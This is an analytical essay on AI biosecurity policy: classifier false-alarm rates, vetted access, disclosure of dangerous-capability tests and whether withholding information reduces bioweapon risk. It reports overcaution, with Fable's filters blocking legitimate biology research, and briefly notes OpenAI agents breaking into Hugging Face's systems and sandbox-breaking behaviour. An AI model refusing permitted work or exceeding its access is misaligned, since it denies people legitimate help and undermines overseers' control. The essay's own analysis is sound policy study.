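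OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In September 2026 it said it planned to widen access to the restricted cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, through a vetted programme. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers biologists at selected institutions a less restricted service, after OpenAI considers factors such as the institutions' biosafety and security controls. In April 2026 the company introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, according to its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). The following month it began giving vetted researchers and government agencies free access for work on biological defence, the Miami Herald reported. That work includes early detection of outbreaks, screening and medical countermeasures, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

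A published warning like the mousepox paper reaches both attackers and defenders, but a company can give defenders a stronger tool than it gives the public. Defenders keep that advantage only as long as attackers lack an equally good tool.

A scheme that vets institutions will still tend to shut out little-known scientists, as Racaniello feared redaction would. In September Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, although Anthropic was working with the government to admit more, including foreign ones. A health ministry dealing with an outbreak abroad might have as good a claim as an American university. Export law has also become an issue again. According to Anthropic's product page, the company restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations after the government approved this and lifted export controls on the model.

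Vetting also does not settle what happens to the results. A scientist who makes a hazardous discovery with Mythos may want to publish it, and that decision again falls to authors and editors. The company can control who uses the model but has much less control over what its users write.

### Ten malicious requests in ten million

Even a very accurate filter will stop far more innocent people than guilty ones if the guilty are rare enough.

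Suppose an AI company receives 10 million biology requests, 10 of which are malicious. Its filter blocks 99 percent of the malicious requests and 0.5 percent of the legitimate ones. On average, it blocks about 10 malicious requests and about 50,000 legitimate ones, or roughly 5,000 legitimate requests for every malicious one.

Even if engineers cut the false-alarm rate to a tenth, 0.05 percent, the filter would still wrongly block about 500 requests for each malicious one. The two numbers would be equal only if the filter wrongly blocked about one legitimate request in a million.

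A flag is therefore very weak evidence that the person who triggered it is malicious. In the example, only about 1 flagged request in 5,000 is. Anthropic is right not to treat a block as a violation, because if a company suspended everyone its filter caught, almost all of them would be innocent customers. A person could review each flag, but at five minutes each, the 50,000 flags would take one reviewer more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work. No company can therefore review each chatbot user as closely as the NSABB reviewed two manuscripts.

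The example is too pessimistic because it treats each request separately. Someone trying to make a weapon would probably need many answers, so a filter that missed some of the requests might still catch the person, which is a good reason to look at how an account behaves over time. The example is also too optimistic, since a blocked attacker may go elsewhere, so stopping the ten requests does not mean preventing ten attacks.

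Whether 50,000 false alarms are too many depends on how much harm each one does. If a student gets a slightly worse explanation of cell division, the harm is tiny, and even a small reduction in the chance of a pandemic would justify it. If a vaccine researcher loses a month, the harm is larger and the trade-off is less clear. The 50,000 include both kinds of people, and the false-alarm rate counts them equally.

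Developers tend to worry more about malicious requests that get through than about false alarms. In June 2025 an OpenAI safety executive said that detection needed "near perfection", with human monitors to catch what the automated systems missed, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). With any given classifier, a company can miss fewer malicious requests only by lowering its threshold for flagging them and accepting more false alarms. To reduce both errors, it needs a better classifier or more information, such as who the user is.

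### How often do filters stop legitimate scientists?

Published measurements don't settle the question. *A Biosecurity Agent* (2025) reports results for experimental safeguards with several levels of strictness. At one setting, they caught 60 percent of harmful requests and wrongly flagged 6.7 percent of harmless ones. A stricter setting resisted deliberate attacks better but produced more false alarms. In the invented example of 10 million requests, the first setting would stop 6 malicious requests and about 670,000 legitimate ones. These results come from one test of a research system, so they don't show how well OpenAI's or Anthropic's filters work, but they do show that the example's 99 percent detection rate and 0.5 percent false-alarm rate may be optimistic.

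Anthropic has released several figures about Fable, but no false-refusal rate. At launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That average covers every kind of user and safeguard, so a virologist might be blocked far more often than a programmer.

In August the company reported that its revised filter had reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent. In September it described the same improvement more narrowly, as 85 percent fewer interventions on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. The later description suggests a smaller gain for working scientists and fits better with the company's admission that Fable was still not usable for professional biology research. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*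 (2026) reported that biology blocks fell by about another 40 percent in November with Fable 5.2. Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before.

These falls are probably real and must have helped a lot of people. But without a starting level, readers can't work out how often the filter makes mistakes. An 85 percent fall could take wrongful blocks from 20 in every 100 legitimate questions to 3, or from 2 to 0.3. To measure the rate, somebody would have to take a sample of requests, have biologists judge which were legitimate, and count how many of those the filter stopped. Anthropic could do this and publish the result by field without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

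Test scores give a rough idea of what scientists lose when their questions are blocked. On a benchmark of scientific computing tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 52.6 percent and Opus 5, the model that takes over biology questions, scored 29.0 percent. The tasks are not all biological, so the loss on a typical virology question could be larger or smaller. On the same benchmark, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 percent and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 percent, which suggests that the filter rarely interferes with science outside a few fields. *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, notes that some newer models score below older ones from the same family on tests of risky biology because their safeguards refuse the tasks.

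Within days of the launch, mattsbiodefense (2026) complained in *Five Things*, a biodefence newsletter, that "super-sensitive safeguards" ruled out any question about biology, and gave examples from its author and from Stephen D. Turner. The newsletter praised the model itself, describing a test in which general biologists working with Mythos matched specialists and did in 16 hours an analysis that would otherwise have taken an estimated 72.5 working days. Anthropic worries about misuse because of abilities like this, which the filter also withheld from the biologists it blocked. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a wider backlash among AI researchers when they learned that Fable would pass biological and chemical questions to an earlier model.

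Such complaints are weak evidence of how common the problem was, since people rarely write newsletters about questions the filter let through. But Anthropic confirmed their substance, saying it had known the filter would frustrate legitimate users and had chosen it anyway because the alternative was to hold back the whole model. It promised vetted access for professional biologists. OpenAI similarly acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work.

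Anthropic's reply was strong in June, when the choice was between a crude filter and no public model, but it gets weaker the longer the filter stays crude. In November, five months after the launch, Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research tasks. By then biologists could apply for access to Mythos, which solves the problem for those who are accepted. There appear to be no public figures on how many have applied, how long they waited or how many Anthropic turned down, so it is hard to say whether the programme serves small laboratories as well as large drug companies.

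## What do AI developers withhold about their dangerous-capability tests?

AI companies cite dangerous-capability evaluations to justify their biology filters, but they publish only part of the results. Anyone checking whether a filter like Fable 5's is justified has to start with the company's own system card. In the H5N1 dispute, the researchers, the editors and the NSABB had separate roles, whereas an AI developer usually runs the tests, judges the danger and decides what to publish.

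### Three tiers of disclosure

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations*, which proposes sorting the information from a biological safety test by who should see it.

| Who may see it | What belongs there | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The public | The research question, general methods, participants' expertise, models tested, a harmless sample task, main findings and limitations | Outsiders can judge the test and build on it at little risk |
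| Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers | Full accounts of how an attack might unfold, detailed methods and interpretation, and techniques for drawing out a model's best performance | Experts need the details to improve the tests, but publishing them could help or inspire attackers |
| The developer, and others who have to act on the information, such as a government agency | Ways to make a particular model give hazardous answers, training data and private test questions | The risks of sharing more widely outweigh the benefits |

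The Forum wants developers to share information more widely only when they are highly confident that doing so is safe. It worries about attention hazards as well as information hazards, since a report on how AI might help with a biological attack could give someone the idea of attempting one.

Some information is meant to be withheld only temporarily. A developer that finds a way around its model's safeguards can tell more people once it has fixed the problem, or after a set period such as 12 months. The software industry has the same practice, called coordinated disclosure.

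Many of the experts wanted developers to publish the techniques they use to get the best performance from a model, because a weak result may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. Others objected, and the Forum put these techniques in the middle tier. It suggests that developers could still publish a rough measure of effort, such as the number of hours spent.

The Forum also recommends keeping the detailed methods of uplift studies within trusted networks or entirely private. These studies compare how well people do a task with and without an AI model, so they measure help to an attacker more directly than a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with a scoring method. The Forum wants developers to publish the methods and results of public benchmarks in full, so the public learns most about benchmarks, the tests least like a real attempt to build a weapon.

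### When the result decides how much to publish

Eight of the 18 kinds of information on the Forum's list can change tier depending on the test result. Some of the experts it consulted wanted more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need details of the test to check that claim, and if the claim is true, those details contain little that an attacker could use. But if a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than an overall risk level.

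This rule makes the most serious findings the hardest to check, although each half of it is sensible. A company whose model fails a virology test can publish sample questions, methods and scores. If a rival's model passes the same test, the rival may announce only that the risk is "high", which outsiders cannot verify.

The H5N1 redaction would also have left the public with a conclusion it could not check, but the NSABB's members had read the full methods, and the journals wanted approved scientists to have them. The Forum's middle tier could similarly give selected people access to details of AI tests that are withheld from the public. The Forum also suggests that developers might exchange test questions through it, but doesn't require them to share anything.

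The rule has a reasonable defence. A developer that declares its model dangerous takes on burdens such as stronger safeguards or a delayed launch, so it has little reason to invent the finding. Declaring a model harmless avoids those burdens, so that claim deserves closer scrutiny. Most false claims will therefore probably be reassuring, although some critics of the GPT-2 release suspected its developer of exaggerating the danger.

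This defence does not cover how far a model has passed the threshold or whether the new safeguards are strong enough, neither of which readers can learn from a risk level alone.

Some results support neither a claim of inability nor a finding of danger, so neither half of the rule covers them. For example, when Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that it could not clearly rule out the risk (Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). The Forum gives no advice for such cases, although outsiders can contribute most when the evidence is unclear.

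### RAND's procedure for its own research

RAND's biosecurity centre has a more formal way of deciding what to publish. Atanda and colleagues wrote it for the centre's own studies, not for AI developers, and their working paper has not been peer-reviewed. They call their term "information hazard of concern" synonymous with DURC, but their definition omits DURC's condition that experts must "reasonably anticipate" the harmful result.

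Researchers fill in a form with two parts. The first has 10 questions and takes less than half an hour. They submit it with the project proposal and describe any hazardous information the work might produce, who could misuse it, and what benefits would be lost by withholding it. The second part has 16 questions and takes about an hour. They complete it within eight weeks of starting the project and no later than its midpoint, when they should know more about what they are likely to find. They repeat both parts at the end of the project, before publication, to catch surprises like the mousepox result.

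The second part produces two scores from 1 to 5, one for the likelihood of harm and one for its consequences. A grid with five rows and five columns turns each pair of scores into one of four risk groups:

- low risk, where the centre publishes as usual;
- intermediate risk, where it publishes the results without hazardous details such as methods or sensitive data;
- high risk, where it shares the results only with people who need them;
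- critical risk, where it does not do the research.

In the paper's example, a study scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences. This puts it in the intermediate group, so the centre would publish it without the methods. A consequence score of 2 is only one step above "negligible", but the DURC definition requires a significant threat. The grid can therefore restrict findings that would probably fall outside the definition the procedure is based on.

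It can also treat very different risks alike. Atanda and colleagues acknowledge that a 0.01 percent chance and a 1 percent chance fall into the same likelihood band. For an attack that would kill a million people, that is the difference between 100 and 10,000 expected deaths. They recommend a separate calculation for unlikely but catastrophic harms, which matter most in biosecurity.

In difficult cases the centre's leaders may choose to convene an "independent review entity" of internal and external experts, which can only advise them. The leaders can overrule a researcher who wants to hide or publish too much, but nobody outside RAND can reverse their decisions.

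AI developers could still learn from the procedure, which requires a written reason for each decision. Atanda and colleagues also suggest that institutions consider publishing statistics on their reviews. A developer could similarly report how many passages it removed from a system card and why, without revealing the passages.

### What three system cards left out

Judging whether developers withhold too much requires a standard for what they should report. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes one for benchmark tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. Its 28 criteria include which threat a test relates to, who graded the answers and how human experts performed. The standard measures only the quality of the reporting, so a report on a dangerous model or a badly designed test could still get full marks.

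McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, AI companies and other organisations, and removed some requirements that might have exposed sensitive information. They also show how to redact a test question without making it useless. Their invented example hides the pathogen and the laboratory steps but still gives the type of task, the length of the missing steps (about 600 words) and the question's difficulty (roughly average for the test).

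If even that would reveal too much, a developer can leave the details out and still meet the standard, as long as it shows them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and includes that party's statement in the system card.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three system cards from spring 2025. The cards covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and were chosen because they were among the most detailed available. The comparison counts 23 criteria in total instead of 28, probably because some are alternatives to each other.

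At least one company partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and at least one fully met eight. The results for individual tests were lower. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

No company met the other seven criteria even partly. None published a sample question, fully described how it got the model's best performance, or specified what results would have changed its conclusion. A developer that doesn't specify this in advance can interpret almost any score as reassuring.

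The missing details could change how a reader understood the results. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people, which made its results look like a modest improvement. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three.

OpenAI reported in its system card that o3 scored 59 percent on a virology test, the same as its predecessor, o1. OpenAI used a version of the test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, which designed the test, later used a harder version in which the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent against 35 percent for o1. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which came out after the system card, but it would have helped to warn readers that the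 easier version might no longer distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

These scores call for some caution because all three researchers had helped write STREAM, and the companies published their system cards before it existed. The low scores show a gap between the companies' habits and the researchers' standard, but the companies had not broken a promise to meet it. Scoring also took judgement, although the researchers discussed their disagreements and invited the companies to object. They thought reporting was becoming more detailed. There appears to be no similar comparison for system cards from 2026.

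### Public safety, trade secrets and saved effort

Developers may leave out a detail because it is dangerous or commercially valuable, or because nobody bothered to include it. Readers cannot tell from the omission alone which reason applies.

Ho and Berg, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, looked at the biological tests of eight AI companies and doubted that information hazards were "the full story" behind what the companies withheld. They pointed to Anthropic's account of a trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25 percent, and Anthropic set one of its danger thresholds at five times that baseline, or 125 percent, which makes sense only if scores can exceed 100. Anthropic did not give the range of possible scores. Publishing the highest possible score would not help an attacker, although publishing the scoring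 guide might well.

The human scores missing from Google DeepMind's report cannot have been secret either, since other researchers had already published them, and the number of questions in a public test cannot be secret. McCaslin and colleagues found that a developer could meet many of their criteria in a few sentences. They also note that company teams often prepare these reports under severe time pressure, which is probably the simplest explanation for many of the gaps.

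In other cases, misuse and commercial concerns both favor withholding information. The techniques that draw out a model's best performance could help someone misuse it, but they could also help a competitor. The Forum cites both concerns as reasons for keeping training data private. In such cases, a company doesn't need to decide which reason it is acting on, and outsiders cannot tell which it was.

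A company may also prefer not to publish an embarrassing result. Ho and Berg argue that developers have an incentive to test too little or report too little, because a worrying finding brings extra safety work. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in strengthening its safeguards, and they gave it credit for reporting ten biological tests for Opus 4, compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. They found no published biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Judging companies only by the gaps in their system cards could be hardest on those that publish the most.

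### Private test questions

Developers have a good reason to keep some test questions private even when they are harmless. If the questions appear online, a later model may learn the answers in training and score higher than its ability warrants. Anthropic used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons for Opus 4, and Reed and colleagues complained that readers could not tell whether these tested recall or the ability to plan. Publishing one redacted example would have helped, with little risk of spoiling the test.

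Private test questions also make it hard to compare companies. Ho and Berg noted that nobody outside the companies knew how OpenAI's o4-mini would do on Anthropic's weapons-acquisition trial, although the two companies' models were broadly similar in ability. One company might therefore call a model dangerous while another released an equally capable one after an easier test.

*Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI tests, asks developers to explain their policy on hazardous details and to consider technical ways of proving that a hidden test is genuine, such as a cryptographic commitment. Before testing a model, the developer runs the file of questions and pass marks through a program that produces a short code, and publishes the code. Nobody can work out the questions from the code, but changing even one word in the file would produce a different one. An outside reviewer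 who later receives the file can run the same program to confirm that the developer has not changed the questions or pass marks.

This would address some suspicions with little effort, but it would not show that the questions were good or that the developer had reported every test it ran, so someone would still have to read the file.

### What an outside reader found

*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by METR, an outside organisation that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. The review did not cover the risk report's two sections on chemical and biological weapons, but those sections raise the same problem of hidden evidence.

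Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether the model had reached the danger threshold, which was whether it could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the employees believed it had. Five had at first given more worrying answers, which Anthropic disclosed, and the company had followed up with them. METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected to the published wording and expected Anthropic to correct it.

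METR also saw the survey questions. The most reassuring answer available was a chance below 50 percent, so employees who put the chance at 1 percent and at 49 percent would have given the same answer. METR concluded that the evidence in the risk report did not establish the claim, but agreed with the claim based on other evidence, including its own tests.

Nobody could build a weapon with any of this information. The case is a good argument for letting outsiders see withheld material, because the reviewer found a factual error and a weak question that readers of the public report could not have found.

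METR's power was limited, however. It did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out. Anthropic could redact sensitive material from the review and veto its publication, although it did neither. METR said it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but not a veto.

METR had more freedom with its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the danger of AI agents acting without permission inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the companies gave METR private information but did not require it to get their approval before publishing. METR states at the start of its report that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to the conclusions. A similar statement from an outside biologist would make a redacted system card considerably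 easier to trust.

### Who can overrule a redaction?

Government institutes are the obvious readers for the most hazardous details, because some of their staff can handle secrets. But under STREAM, an institute can only confirm what it saw or decline to give a statement. Declining would put pressure on the developer if readers noticed that the statement was missing. One expert consulted by Atanda and colleagues also warned that information is very hard to control once a government has it.

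Embedded evaluators would see much more. These are outsiders who work in a company's offices and have access similar to that of its own risk assessors, including to its systems, staff and documents. METR tried this for three weeks at Anthropic in March 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that July, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then committed his company to hosting evaluators continuously, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them access like that of employees.

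Under Amodei's proposal, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, a company could remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or commercially sensitive information, as well as other parties' secrets, but it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep editorial control and to tell readers when a redaction matters to the conclusions. These measures would discourage abuse, but "commercially sensitive" is a broad category, and the proposal doesn't make clear who would settle disputes over what counts.

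The law, too, mostly lets developers decide what to withhold. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, lets them redact published safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This is useful because readers can at least learn whether a company claims to be protecting the public or its business.

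The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets companies that sign it publish summaries with sensitive material removed, while the European Commission's AI Office receives the fuller report. The code also requires qualified independent evaluators to take part in testing. New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025, would have let state officials see a company's safety protocol nearly unredacted, but later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they comply with it.

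| Arrangement | Who reads the withheld material | Who controls the public version |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM statement | An independent party, such as a government institute | The developer, though the independent party can refuse to vouch for it |
| METR's review of Anthropic's risk report | METR, for the material Anthropic shared | METR wrote the review, but Anthropic could redact or veto it |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | METR, for the material four companies shared | METR |
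| Embedded evaluators, as Amodei proposed | Evaluators inside the company | The evaluators, subject to the company's redactions |
| California's SB 53 | Nobody automatically | The developer, which must justify its redactions |
| EU code of practice | The AI Office, for the fuller report | The developer |

None of these arrangements clearly lets an outsider restore a passage that a developer has removed from its own system card. That is probably right for instructions that could help someone make a weapon, because an evaluator who published them by mistake could not take them back. It is harder to defend for a missing sample size or an awkward survey answer. An outside reader could have the final say on whether a detail is hazardous, while the developer keeps the right to protect genuine trade secrets.

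The law requires inspectors on site in some other industries, whereas AI evaluators depend on an invitation that the company can withdraw. Charnock and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every power plant, and that American slaughterhouses cannot operate without a federal inspector present.

Biology also has a shortage of reviewers with both expertise and access. METR has seen more private company material than most outsiders, but says it lacks expertise in biological and chemical weapons. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators begin with the behaviour and control of AI agents rather than biological tests. Specialists such as SecureBio test models for biological risk, sometimes with the safeguards removed, but outside testers have usually connected to the model remotely, without access to the company's internal records.

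## How much does withholding information reduce the danger?

Withholding information, such as a passage in a system card, makes the public safer only if someone who wants to do harm needs that information and can't easily get it elsewhere. The NSABB assumed this was the case when it asked for redactions to the H5N1 papers, and AI companies assume it when their models refuse questions about virology. The assumption is hard to test because so few people have tried to build a biological weapon.

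### Who gains from a published result?

Shevlane and Dafoe, who traced the arguments over GPT-2, also proposed a general way to judge whether publishing a hazardous result makes misuse more likely. Publication can help both people who want to misuse the result and people who want to guard against misuse, so the answer depends on which group gains more. Shevlane and Dafoe consider only these effects on security, but open science has other benefits, so a result could be worth publishing even if it made attacks slightly easier.

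Attackers gain little from a paper if they could have made the discovery themselves or learned it from an accomplice. They also gain little if they can't understand the paper, or if it supplies only one of many things they lack. The people who gain most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, skilled enough to apply a finding but not to make it. A state laboratory may be above this zone and an amateur below it. The zone also depends on what the researchers release. A scientific insight mostly helps people who were close to reaching it themselves, while a finished tool helps people with much less skill.

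Defenders gain from a paper if it tells them something new and they can act on it. They can act on it only if an effective defence is possible and somebody gets that defence to everyone who needs it. Shevlane and Dafoe expect fields to differ mainly because of the last two conditions.

A software company can often fix a flaw quickly and deliver the fix through automatic updates. Software flaws are also fairly easy to find, so attackers may well discover them without help. Biology is less favourable to openness because scientists cannot make a vaccine against every virus. There is still no vaccine for HIV, and defenders can do little with a warning about a virus like that. Nuclear engineering is an extreme case, since the design of a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better shelter.

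AI misuse often exploits social habits, such as recognising people by voice, which are harder to change than software. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Software that detects artificial speech might help, but it could mean monitoring private calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, more often than publishing software flaws does.

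"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) is about publishing AI research, particularly research that could be used to fake text and voices. When a chatbot helps with biology, the defences are vaccines, disease surveillance and DNA screening, so biology seems a better guide than AI research to how well defenders can respond. Withholding a paper matters most for people in a Goldilocks zone, who are skilled enough to use the research but not to make the discovery themselves. A chatbot might extend that zone to amateurs by explaining virology papers they could not follow alone.

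There are many more unsophisticated would-be attackers than expert weapon-makers. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that scientists can widely share an easily discovered hazard if the only likely attackers are a few sophisticated groups, because those groups probably know it already. But publicising it can be risky if there are many unsophisticated attackers, since some of them would never have discovered it. This is a reasonable argument for a chatbot to withhold some facts that an expert could find in an afternoon.

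### An illustration with two numbers

Suppose, using invented figures, that a model withholds a piece of information from an attacker who has a 90 percent chance of finding it elsewhere. Suppose also that in 10 percent of cases the attack would succeed with the information and fail without it. Withholding it makes a difference only if the attacker needs it and cannot find it elsewhere. The chance of both is 0.10 × 0.10, or 0.01, so withholding the information prevents the attack in 1 percent of cases.

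The answer changes a good deal with either figure.

| Chance of finding the information elsewhere | Cases in which it is the missing piece | Share of the feared harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 5% |
| 90% | 50% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |

Two experts could easily disagree about whether an attacker has a 90 or a 99 percent chance of finding the information despite the restriction, since both figures mean the attacker will probably find it. Yet the restriction is ten times as useful if the correct figure is 90 percent, because the attacker then has a 10 percent chance of not finding the information, rather than 1 percent.

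The calculation also treats the two figures as unrelated, which probably overstates how much withholding information reduces the danger. Someone who lacks only one piece of information is likely to be skilled, and a skilled person is more likely to find it.

Withholding information can be worthwhile even if it averts only 1 percent of the harm, provided the harm is very large. Suppose the feared attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in any year and would kill 10 million people. That is 10,000 expected deaths a year, so averting 1 percent would save an average of 100 lives a year. If the attack would kill only ten people, the same restriction would save an average of one life every 10,000 years. It therefore made sense for the DURC definition to require a large-scale threat.

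This reasoning can justify almost any restriction if someone imagines a large enough death toll. A fair calculation must also count the expected deaths the restriction causes. If withholding the information delayed a vaccine and the delay caused more than 100 expected deaths a year, the restriction would do more harm than good, even though it worked as intended.

The 90 percent figure also depends partly on what other developers do. If attackers can get the same answer from a rival's model, a company may conclude that its refusal achieves little, and the rival can reason the same way. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument when researchers use it to justify publishing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to adopt. If every developer refused and the attacker's chance of finding the information fell to 50 percent, the refusals would together avert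 5 percent of the harm instead of 1 percent. But a company can only choose for itself, and once someone releases a capable model that anyone can download, other developers cannot undo the release by refusing.

### Does practical skill matter more than information?

How often withholding information would stop attackers depends on what else they lack. Some scholars of weapons programmes think attackers mostly lack tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and cannot fully write down.

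In *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, Kathleen Vogel studied how weapons expertise develops and how it might pass from former Soviet scientists to other countries or terrorist groups. *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015), a book review, credits her with identifying the need for tacit knowledge. The review contrasts this with the standard account, in which simpler techniques and widely available microbes make an attack increasingly likely. That account led a US commission to predict in 2008 that an attack, most likely with a biological weapon, would occur by 2013, but no mass-casualty biological attack followed.

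Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, makes the argument in more detail in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. Her main example is a Soviet anthrax weapon designed at an institute in Russia. The designers sent samples and extensive instructions to a factory in Kazakhstan, but the factory still took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until some of the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the process to the site took three years of further experiments. The staff were professionals with state funding and the full written method, so their difficulty is strong evidence that instructions alone are not enough.

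Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that some of this knowledge belongs to teams and disappears when their members separate. *Barriers to Bioweapons*, an earlier article by Ouagrham-Gormley, applied a similar analysis to South Africa's programme and to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese religious group that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. Poor management and organisation can hold back small programmes as well as large ones, and members of a secret programme also cannot share knowledge freely. Aum Shinrikyo tried for four years to produce and spread two biological agents, and failed.

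Another example is al-Qaeda's anthrax programme in Afghanistan, whose members collected articles from scientific journals. US forces learned this from documents they found there after the 2001 invasion. *Understanding Threats to Scientific Openness* (Petro and Relman, 2003), a short article in *Science*, discussed recent findings on how open science might help bioterrorists and called for closer contact between scientists and security officials. Relman later voted against publishing Fouchier's paper.

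Al-Qaeda made little progress with the papers. Its anthrax programme had a laboratory and at least two people with scientific training, including Yazid Sufaat, the Malaysian whom the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida’s Anthrax Program* describes as formerly responsible for it, but there is no public evidence that it produced a usable weapon. The invasion of Afghanistan cut the work short, so nobody knows what more time would have allowed. The case does show that some terrorists read the scientific literature. The anthrax letters of 2001 suggest how much skill matters, since the US government concluded that the sender was most likely a professional microbiologist.

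If skill is the main barrier, redacting a paper does little to reduce the danger. But unlike a paper, a language model can coach a user through failed experiments, even using photographs of them. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that models can troubleshoot laboratory work and substitute for knowledge that once took decades of experience to acquire.

Ouagrham-Gormley replies that novices cannot tell when a model's advice is wrong, and that even correct advice does not give them practical skill or adapt a method to their own equipment. The first point gets weaker as models improve, because someone who receives correct advice doesn't need to judge it. The second is more durable. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled biological threats* similarly describes the move from design to physical testing as a significant obstacle, whatever AI contributes to the design.

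She also points out that an attacker who has a microbe in a laboratory must still produce it in quantity, keep it stable and spread it to use it as a weapon. This argument is persuasive for anthrax, which does not normally pass from person to person, but less so for a virus that could cause a pandemic.

### What novices achieved in a laboratory

The best direct test of the coaching argument is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience used a harmless virus in five tasks that modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no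 instruction beyond safety and a short course on using language models.

The trial used models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers, so it measured roughly how much help a perfect filter could withhold from a novice who still had internet access.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people with language models did (5.2 percent), as did five with only the internet (6.6 percent). The difference is far too small to suggest that the models made people less successful, but there was no sign of a large benefit.

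The models may have helped a little with individual tasks. In growing cells, 68.8 percent of the people with models succeeded, against 55.3 percent of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Combining the results for all five tasks, the researchers estimated that access to a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from a drop of about a quarter to more than a doubling. People with models also got further through most procedures, even when they did not finish.

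These estimates give a rough idea of how much a refusal could prevent. If a model makes success 1.4 times as likely, about 30 percent of its users' successes would not have happened without it. At the top of the interval, the figure is about 60 percent. Both figures are much higher than the 1 percent in the invented example, but they concern novices' success at one laboratory task. An attack would require many more steps that the trial left out, including buying materials and setting up a laboratory.

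The trial also had less power to detect an effect than planned. Its designers had assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the language-model group would complete the central tasks, but so few people did that the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A separate group of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12 and 27 percent, which were also too high.

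The details fit the tacit-knowledge argument less well than the main result does. More than half of the people without a model managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which suggests that novices can learn some practical skills from videos, without a mentor or a chatbot.

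### Wrong advice and newer models

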